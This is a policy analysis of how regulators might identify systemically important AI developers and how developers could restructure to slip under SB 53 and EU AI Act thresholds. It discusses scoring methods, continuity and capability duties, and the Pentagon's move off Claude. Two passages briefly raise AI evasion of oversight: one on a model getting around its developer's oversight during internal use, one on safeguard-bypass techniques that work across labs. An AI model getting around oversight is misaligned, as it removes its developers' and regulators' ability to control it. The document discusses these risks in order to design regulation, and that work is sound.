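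In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that business customers probably suffered little, because they had only just got access to the models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's older Claude models stayed available, so customers also had an alternative. The episode therefore shows that customers could cope without Anthropic's newest models for a few weeks, but not what would happen if Anthropic itself went offline.

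Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After labeling the company a supply chain risk, the Pentagon allowed six months to phase out its products. A source close to the contractor Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another was "simple." Everything built around Claude was harder to move. Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, and that some staff had gone back to querying data in Excel. The head of one contractor expected that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

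The move took about seven months. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10 and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department missed its first target of late August because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites a BBC story. Michael said many users preferred the replacements. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both men had an interest in saying the move went well, but the department clearly managed it.

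Seven months is still a poor estimate of the damage from an outage. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, which would not be possible in a sudden failure. But an organization in an emergency might skip some of the approvals that slowed the Pentagon down. Michael called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

A regulator could get a more useful figure by asking critical operators to turn a model off for a day and time how long each function takes to restore. Research on individual workers has begun to use this method. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models, on the grounds that people often notice how much they rely on a technology only when it is gone. But a drill at one company cannot show whether rival developers could serve all the displaced users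 at once, so the regulator would also need figures on the rivals' spare computing capacity.

### Complexity and oversight

For a bank, complexity makes a failure slower and more expensive to clean up. The AI equivalent is a model that acts inside many other systems. A chatbot that drafts text is easy to disconnect, but customers may have to trace thousands of actions after a fault in an agent that can change code, move money and instruct other agents. A regulator could count the systems that a developer's models can change without a person's approval. No public figures for this seem to exist, and developers may not know what permissions their customers have granted.

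Unlike the other factors, existing oversight is a poor measure of how much damage a failure would cause. A well-supervised developer with a million customers can still have an outage. Oversight is more useful later, when the regulator decides which extra duties a designated company needs. For example, if officials already inspect a developer's security, a second inspection would add cost but little safety.

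### A worked score

Suppose a market has three developers, and the regulator can measure only three indicators. As in the bank formula, each percentage point is worth 100 points, and a developer's score is the average of the three.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business use | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of reliant critical operators | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of frontier compute | 50% | 20% | 30% |
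| Score | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

A's score, for example, is (6,000 + 4,000 + 5,000) ÷ 3 = 5,000. If the regulator sets the cut-off at 2,800, A and B are covered.

This result makes sense if the aim is to prevent disruption, because A and B together account for 90 percent of business use and 80 percent of the reliant operators. The score also handles B well, since B has only a fifth of the frontier compute but as many reliant operators as A.

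Now suppose that C has the most dangerous model. It can find and exploit software flaws that neither A's nor B's models can, and C has sold it to only a few customers. C's score stays at 2,000, because two of the three indicators measure dependence and the third measures computing resources.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Let w be the weight on compute, and split the rest equally between the other two indicators. Then:

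B's score = 3,500 − 1,500w

C's score = 1,500 + 1,500w

C reaches 2,800 only if compute gets about 87 percent of the weight, and by then B has fallen to 2,200. The two scores always add up to 5,000, so no choice of w puts both developers above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 2,000 would cover every developer and make the score pointless.

Adding a fourth indicator for dangerous capability would have a limited effect, because a strong result would still be averaged with three measures of something else. And if the indicator were a share of the market's total, C's score would fall as soon as A trained an equally dangerous model, even though C's model would be no less dangerous.

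One existing model is already in a position close to C's. When the government let Anthropic bring back its two models, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organizations, according to Free Press Journal. Mythos had few customers partly because officials were worried about what it could do. Anthropic would still get a high score because of its other products, but a new laboratory whose only product was a model like Mythos would not.

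### Two risks need two tests

Dependence and capability also call for different duties. A developer that hospitals and power companies rely on should give notice before it withdraws a model, keep older versions running for a time, and make it practical for customers to move their work elsewhere. Its customers should have a backup and practice using it. A developer with a dangerous model should test it before and after release, protect the weights from theft, control who can use it, and be able to shut it down.

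If one list triggers all these duties, B has to pay for extensive tests of models that may be unremarkable, and C has no duties. If an official adds C to the list by hand, C has to write continuity plans even though it has few customers.

The duties can also conflict. The June export controls responded to a capability risk, but they caused the sudden loss of service that a continuity rule is meant to prevent. A law should specify which duty takes priority. It would be reasonable to let a safety order override the duty to keep a model running, provided that critical operators have a fallback. Anthropic's relaunch of Fable 5 included a small-scale fallback. If its safeguards block a request, the user gets the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to Free Press Journal. Many functions, though not all, will work with a weaker model.

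Separate tests for business customers and model capability would help a regulator catch the cases it is most likely to miss, such as an unreleased model, a new laboratory with few sales, or an old model that thousands of businesses have built into their software and forgotten about. The argument for keeping one list is that the developers with the most business customers mostly also have the most capable models, so two tests would currently produce similar lists at greater expense. One agency could run both tests, so a company that meets both could deal with a single supervisor.

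Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act could overlook small AI systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that society barely uses. They think the act ties systemic risk too closely to the most advanced models, whereas in finance the term refers to failures that spread through a system.

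They are right that the threshold is a poor test of dependence. But covering a large, little-used model may not be a mistake, since it can still be stolen or misused. Hacker and colleagues want systemic risk to include more kinds of harm. That might bring the neglected harms into the law, but a broader label would make it even more important to specify which risk each duty addresses.

They also identify the risk that several models trained on similar data could fail in the same way at the same time, even if each had a small market share. No score for individual developers would measure this risk.

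### A score that multiplies

Mehta has the most detailed proposal for borrowing from bank regulation. It covers models that laboratories use internally, and would start as a voluntary pilot. Its main measure is "Effective Compute-at-Risk," an estimate of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. In Mehta's example, a laboratory has an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three values gives about 3.2 × 10^25. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for autonomy (0.85) and reach (0.25). This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25,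 above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier.

A laboratory that reveals less gets a higher score, which is a good answer to the problem of private data. Mehta treats testing similarly, giving more credit for hours worked by independent testers with deep access. The agent's 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000.

Because the factors are multiplied, however, a laboratory that seals off its most capable model brings R, and therefore the score, close to zero, even though a thief could take the weights or the laboratory could connect the model to other systems next week. Mehta adds a small minimum value for R to address this, but it may not change how anyone treats the model. With the same compute and full autonomy, the minimum would have to be about 0.17 to put the sealed model in the top tier, and that is higher than the reach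 of the research agent already in use.

Mehta's proposal also has a better safeguard, which tightens controls immediately if a model crosses a preset line on a test of dangerous capabilities, whatever its other scores. The proposed tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" would also cover C, which an average misses, because a laboratory could qualify through its capabilities alone. But Mehta sets no cut-offs for the tier, and its requirements would scale with a laboratory's overall footprint, even though the danger may come from something else.

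The proposal is more useful for risks that several laboratories share. A coordinator would look for training data, cloud providers and software tools that laboratories have in common. It would also raise an alarm if, for example, the same technique for bypassing safeguards worked at two laboratories in one reporting period, a pattern no single laboratory could see. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry, as some bank capital requirements do during a credit boom.

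Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Nobody can audit a capability the way accountants audit a bank's balance sheet, and no market price moves as a laboratory becomes riskier. A central bank can lend to stop a panic after it has begun, but nothing comparable would stop a misbehaving model that had already spread. These are good reasons to use the scores to decide which developers to examine, and to be wary of treating a low score as proof of safety.

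### Does the label promise a rescue?

Critics of designation in finance have long argued that a list of systemically important companies is also a list of companies the government will rescue. If lenders believe this, they will charge those companies less to borrow, which rewards them for being dangerous and puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

In a 2014 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used 42 statistical models to compare what large and small US bank holding companies paid to borrow in the bond market. In all 42, the large companies paid less in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more from 2011 to 2013. But results from most of the models also suggested that the large companies' advantage would return if credit conditions became as bad as in 2008. GAO studied size rather than designation, and many rules changed in those years, so its results cannot isolate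 the effect of designating a bank as systemically important.

A 2015 study by Sebastian Moenninghoff, Steven Ongena and Axel Wieandt examined how bank share prices reacted to news about the international rules for G-SIBs. The rules reduced the value of the banks they covered, but the official naming of those banks offset part of the loss, apparently because investors saw some promise of support in the label.

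The behavior of the nonbank companies supports the same conclusion. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day it won its court case against designation, and GE Capital also wanted to lose its designation. The companies would have had less reason to oppose designation if it had made them money overall. The government rescued AIG in 2008 and SVB's depositors in 2023 without having designated either company, so rescues do not depend on designation.

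An AI list based on dependence could still create an expectation of rescue, because officials would be saying that the country relies on the company. The regulator could weaken that expectation by requiring a plan to keep essential models running under another operator while shareholders and lenders took their losses. This should be easier than taking over a bank, if the new operator had the weights, the staff and enough computing power. A list based on capability has much less of this problem, because the danger a model poses is no reason to save the company that made it.

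Designation might also entrench the leading developers. Mehta warns that heavy compliance costs can be more than any but the large laboratories can afford. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models already tends toward natural monopoly, because training is expensive but serving each additional customer costs little. They thought the leading developers might need to be regulated like public utilities. They also thought concentration might have a benefit, since a company with fewer rivals may face less pressure to release unsafe products.

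The market has stayed concentrated since then, but its leader has changed. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among the businesses in Ramp's data, and SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points in October. A badly designed label could slow such changes, particularly if governments or large customers treated it as a seal of approval and bought only from designated developers.

Continuity duties need not have this effect, because the regulator can scale them to the number of critical operators that rely on a developer, and a newcomer has few or none. Security and testing duties are harder to scale. A dangerous model stolen from a small laboratory can do as much harm as one stolen from a large laboratory, so both need equally good protection. The government could lower the small laboratory's costs by running some of the tests itself.

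## Restructuring to avoid AI oversight, and the rules against it

A developer whose score or revenue is above a cut-off can sometimes get below it by changing its corporate form, as banks and insurers have done. There is no well-documented case yet of an AI developer reorganizing mainly to escape an AI safety law, partly because the duties are still light. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, records that late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Few companies would restructure a multibillion-dollar laboratory to avoid a penalty of that size. They would have more reason to if a law could delay a launch.

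Most of the methods are already familiar in the industry, but companies have used them for other purposes.

| Change of form | Has it happened? | What a developer might avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting research from sales | Only feared | Revenue and market-share tests |
| Moving a lab to a partner or joint venture | Partnerships are common, for commercial reasons | Counting the parent's revenue |
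| Licensing technology and hiring the staff | Yes, from 2024, amid suspicion that the aim was to avoid merger review | Tests tied to the company that trained the model |
| Training abroad | Only feared, though a company has withheld models from the EU | A whole jurisdiction |
| Building in stages on another model | Common practice, with no known case of evasion | Compute thresholds |
| Keeping a model for internal use | Common practice, mostly before release | Duties that begin at release |

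### Splitting a developer in two

Developer A, from the invented market in the previous section, scored 5,000 against a cut-off of 2,800. Suppose A splits into two equal companies. Each has 30 percent of business use, 20 percent of the reliant critical operators and 25 percent of frontier compute, so each scores (3,000 + 2,000 + 2,500) ÷ 3 = 2,500. Both fall below the cut-off, which leaves B, with 3,000, as the only covered developer. If the law adds affiliates together and the same owners control both halves, their combined score is still 5,000 and both stay covered.

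If the two companies really are independent, the split removes some of the risk, because an outage at one need not stop the other. But both would probably start with copies of the same model, so a flaw in it could still affect 60 percent of business use. The split also doesn't reduce capability risk, since each company has the whole model. Even a genuine split is therefore a poor reason to lift testing and security duties.

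Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar trick under their spending trigger. A developer that spends $1.4 billion a year on research could split the work between two companies that spend $700 million each, keeping both below the $1 billion threshold. They answer that the law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, or combine related companies in a bankruptcy. Labor law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They also expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier.

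They are probably right about a split this crude. But courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and usually only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator needs to know in advance which companies it supervises. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates. Adding affiliates to the wording would be safer than relying on a judge to include them.

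A group could also put its researchers in one company and its sales staff in another, so that the company training the models had almost no revenue. But the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, and defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. Two companies personally controlled by the same founder would therefore be affiliates, even if neither owned shares in the other.

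### A real separation under SB 53

A hypothetical corporate group has $700 million in annual revenue, including $100 million from its AI lab, which has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

| The lab's position | Revenue that counts | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of the group | $700 million | Large frontier developer |
| Sister company under the same controlling owner | $700 million | Large frontier developer |
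| Independent company | $100 million | Frontier developer with lighter duties |

The independent lab would still have to publish basic facts about each new model it released and report serious incidents. It would no longer have to publish a safety framework or send summaries to the state about the risks from models it uses internally. Dropping these requirements fits SB 53's aim of putting the heavier duties on "well-resourced" developers, but the lab would have the same model and staff as before, so the capability risk would be unchanged.

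The test is still in force, but SB 53 does not define control, so it is unclear whether a former parent with 30 percent of the shares and two board seats would still be an affiliate. The law also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year but does not specify whether to count the lab's current affiliates or the ones it had that year. If the lab became independent on July 1, 2027, it could argue that its revenue figure fell to $100 million that day. The state could reply that the group earned $700 million in 2026, which would keep the lab covered for the rest of 2027.

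A larger gap is that the affiliate rule applies to revenue but not to compute. A frontier developer is a "person" who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a sister company continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither company crossed the threshold on its own. SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, so a judge might treat the two as one developer. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test, as it did for revenue.

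### Partners and joint ventures

Control is harder to judge when a large company funds a lab without owning most of it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and has supplied much of its computing power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the partnership for more than a year and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Under SB 53, control matters much less for OpenAI, whose own revenue is far above $500 million, than it would for a new lab with no sales and one rich backer.

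A joint venture owned equally by two companies poses the same problem, because each owner can block decisions but neither can make them alone. A law could treat the venture as an affiliate of both owners. That would prevent a company from avoiding oversight by reducing its stake to just below a majority, but it might also attribute the venture's models to an owner that had no say in training them.

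EU law depends less on ownership. It puts the duties on the "provider," which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that pays a contractor to train a model and then sells it is the provider, so it can't avoid the duties by outsourcing the training. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. Members could still choose a coordinator with few staff and little money, which would leave the wrong company responsible for testing the model.

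### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. It also licensed Inflection's models. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for the license. Inflection continued as a separate company with new management, so Microsoft had not formally bought it. Later that year Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

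Competition regulators judged the deal by its substance rather than its legal form. In September 2024 the CMA found that the team, its know-how and the license together amounted to a business that Microsoft had acquired, which meant it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but the deal did not meet the ordinary thresholds that would have given it jurisdiction. It dropped the matter after an EU court ruling led seven member states to withdraw their requests for a review.

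A deal like the one between Microsoft and Inflection could expose a gap in an AI safety law, though those companies were not trying to avoid one. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a large model or starts to train one. If most of a covered lab's researchers moved to a new company that licensed the lab's model, the old lab would still be a frontier developer, but the people able to build the next model would work elsewhere. Their new company would have no status under SB 53 until it began a large enough training run of its own. If it had no large affiliates, it would also start with no revenue.

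A successor clause could fix this by passing the old lab's status to a company that hires most of its research staff and obtains its model within 12 months, for example. The clause would need both conditions because a hiring condition alone would discourage researchers from changing jobs and might make other companies unwilling to hire staff from a lab in trouble. If licensing the model were enough, the clause would also cover ordinary customers.

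### Training abroad and leaving a market

A developer that still wants European customers cannot avoid the EU's AI Act by moving a data center. The European Commission applies the Act to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. California's SB 53 also contains no reference to where training takes place, although the state might struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff, assets or business there.

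A developer can also stay out of a market, though it gives up business there. In September 2024, Meta released its Llama 3.2 models under a license that barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images. Meta had complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main dispute with European regulators was about data protection.

The Commission's guidelines cover models that reach the EU through another company's product. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The developer is normally the provider, but if it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use in the EU, the software company becomes the provider instead. This keeps someone responsible, but the software company may know little about how the developer trained the model and have no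 power to change it.

### Building on another company's model

The EU's rule for modified models comes closest to addressing training in stages. As an indicative threshold, the Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

If an original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the cutoff for becoming a provider by modifying it is one third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP (30 percent) does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (about 37 percent) does. Because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, so the second company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

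A modifier that does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it must use a fixed threshold instead. For an original with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which both companies would exceed. The fixed threshold gives modifiers a reason to get the figure or estimate it honestly. But the guidelines accept a 30 percent error margin, so careful estimates of the original's compute could put the one-third threshold anywhere from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and either company could fall on either side of it.

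The rule is still in place. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October, reports that the EU amended the Act in May 2026, but that the chapter on general-purpose models still applies, with enforcement since August 2. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third rule and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

Companies could still build a much stronger model in steps. If four unrelated companies modified the model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, they would add 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the original training run, and none would cross the one-third threshold. This would not work inside one company, because the Commission treats later work by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model.

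Another gap lies just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24 more. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modification used less than a third of the original model's compute, so the second company is not the modified model's provider, and the first company's model is still below the threshold.

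The European Commission has some room to deal with such cases because the one-third line is only an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore hold a company responsible for a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous. The company might not expect this, since the FAQ presents the one-third line as if it were the whole test.

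Distillation is an easier way to avoid oversight. A developer can train a very large "parent" model, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute the parent uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. A parent trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore produce a capable model that officially used 6 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the guidelines also treat all of a provider's work after a large training run as part of one model, and mention distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary between models. A regulator could use that passage to argue that the parent and the smaller one are the same model. The Commission would do better to explicitly count the parent's training when one company or its affiliates own both.

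### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer may be able to profit from its best model without selling it, by using it to write software, trade on financial markets or design the next model. In the EU, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer support would probably count as being on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a model might fall outside the law while it was used only to help engineers develop other models.

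California's SB 53 covers more of this ground because it applies once a developer trains a model, even if the developer never releases it. Large frontier developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments made these summaries confidential. Confidentiality should make developers more candid, but outsiders cannot check whether the state acts on the summaries.

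The rules are again weakest for small labs. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a report only when it deploys a model. If it never deploys the model, it must still report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the model exists. An independent lab like the one in the revenue example could therefore work on a dangerous model for years without publishing anything about it.

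### Drafting rules that are hard to escape

Adding up everything under common control is the most useful tool, and it should apply to compute, research spending and customers as well as revenue. Its drawbacks depend on how a law defines control. US banking law treats 25 percent of a company's voting shares as control, and regulators can also find a "controlling influence" below that level. If an AI law copied the 25 percent rule, an investment fund that owned 30 percent of both a small lab and a supermarket chain would make them affiliates. The supermarket's sales could then push the lab over a revenue threshold, even though the lab couldn't use that money. A law could exempt investors who have no board seats, no access to the model's weights and no say in training. The regulator would also have to read contracts, since a company that supplies all of a lab's computing power may have more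 influence than its shareholders.

**Look-back periods.** A law could classify a lab by its group's highest revenue in the past three years. The lab separated from the $700 million group would stay in the heavier category for a few more years, long enough for the regulator to see whether the separation was real. But the lab would have to pay for those duties out of $100 million in revenue. Limiting the look-back to companies that had recently left a larger group would spare a lab whose own sales had fallen.

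Counting compute across stages stops companies from avoiding oversight by dividing up a training run, but it requires knowing the compute used at earlier stages, which developers often keep confidential. A law that counted every earlier stage and set no minimum for the latest one would also cover a hospital that made a tiny adjustment to a large model. The EU's one-third rule exempts the hospital, but it also misses the chain of four modifiers. A running total of all changes since a provider last tested the model in full could catch the chain. However, someone would have to keep that total, which would be difficult for an open-weight model that anyone can copy.

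A general anti-circumvention clause can cover arrangements that lawmakers did not foresee. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its platform services to get around the act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this, and it can demand information when it suspects a company of doing so.

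Like the anti-evasion power in Dodd-Frank, the phrase "in order to" raises the problem of proving motive. A clause based on effects would be easier to enforce. It might apply whenever a restructuring took a developer below a threshold while the same people kept control of the same model. But honest companies would be unsure whether a sale would trigger it. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by ruling on a planned restructuring in advance, within a fixed period, provided the company disclosed all relevant agreements.

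If regulators can designate developers or models below the threshold, evasion is less rewarding, because staying under the threshold no longer guarantees that a company is exempt. The EU has this power. California considered something similar, but amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A state agency will instead advise the legislature every year. This gives companies more certainty but leaves loopholes open until lawmakers act.

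The EU's version is less predictable than it could be. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year but had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Developers below the threshold need those criteria to know what could still get their models designated, though reviewing the threshold first is understandable because it affects more companies.

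**Release on evidence of lower risk.** Once a law covers a developer, the duties could continue until the developer shows that the danger has fallen. The EU already does this in part. A provider that argues that its model poses no systemic risk must keep complying while the Commission considers the argument. Planned or existing safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. A provider that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

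These conditions would suit a restructured developer well. The drawback is that a company that has become safer must keep paying for compliance until the regulator decides, which could become expensive if the regulator is slow. A deadline would help, but if coverage ended automatically when the regulator missed it, the developer would have a reason to delay the review. It would be safer to suspend the most expensive reporting duties after the deadline and keep security requirements in force.

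None of these tools works if the regulator has false figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter criticizing the EU's reliance on providers' own declarations for its most demanding duties. The letter's supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. They are right that verification matters for classification as well as safety, because a company that can misreport its compute has no need to restructure.

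California could address some of these problems through its Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions, which are due by January 1, 2027. The Legislature requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A broad anti-circumvention clause fits these aims poorly because it depends on a later judgment about a company's reasons. Adding affiliates to the compute test would work well, since a group can add up its planned compute before training begins.
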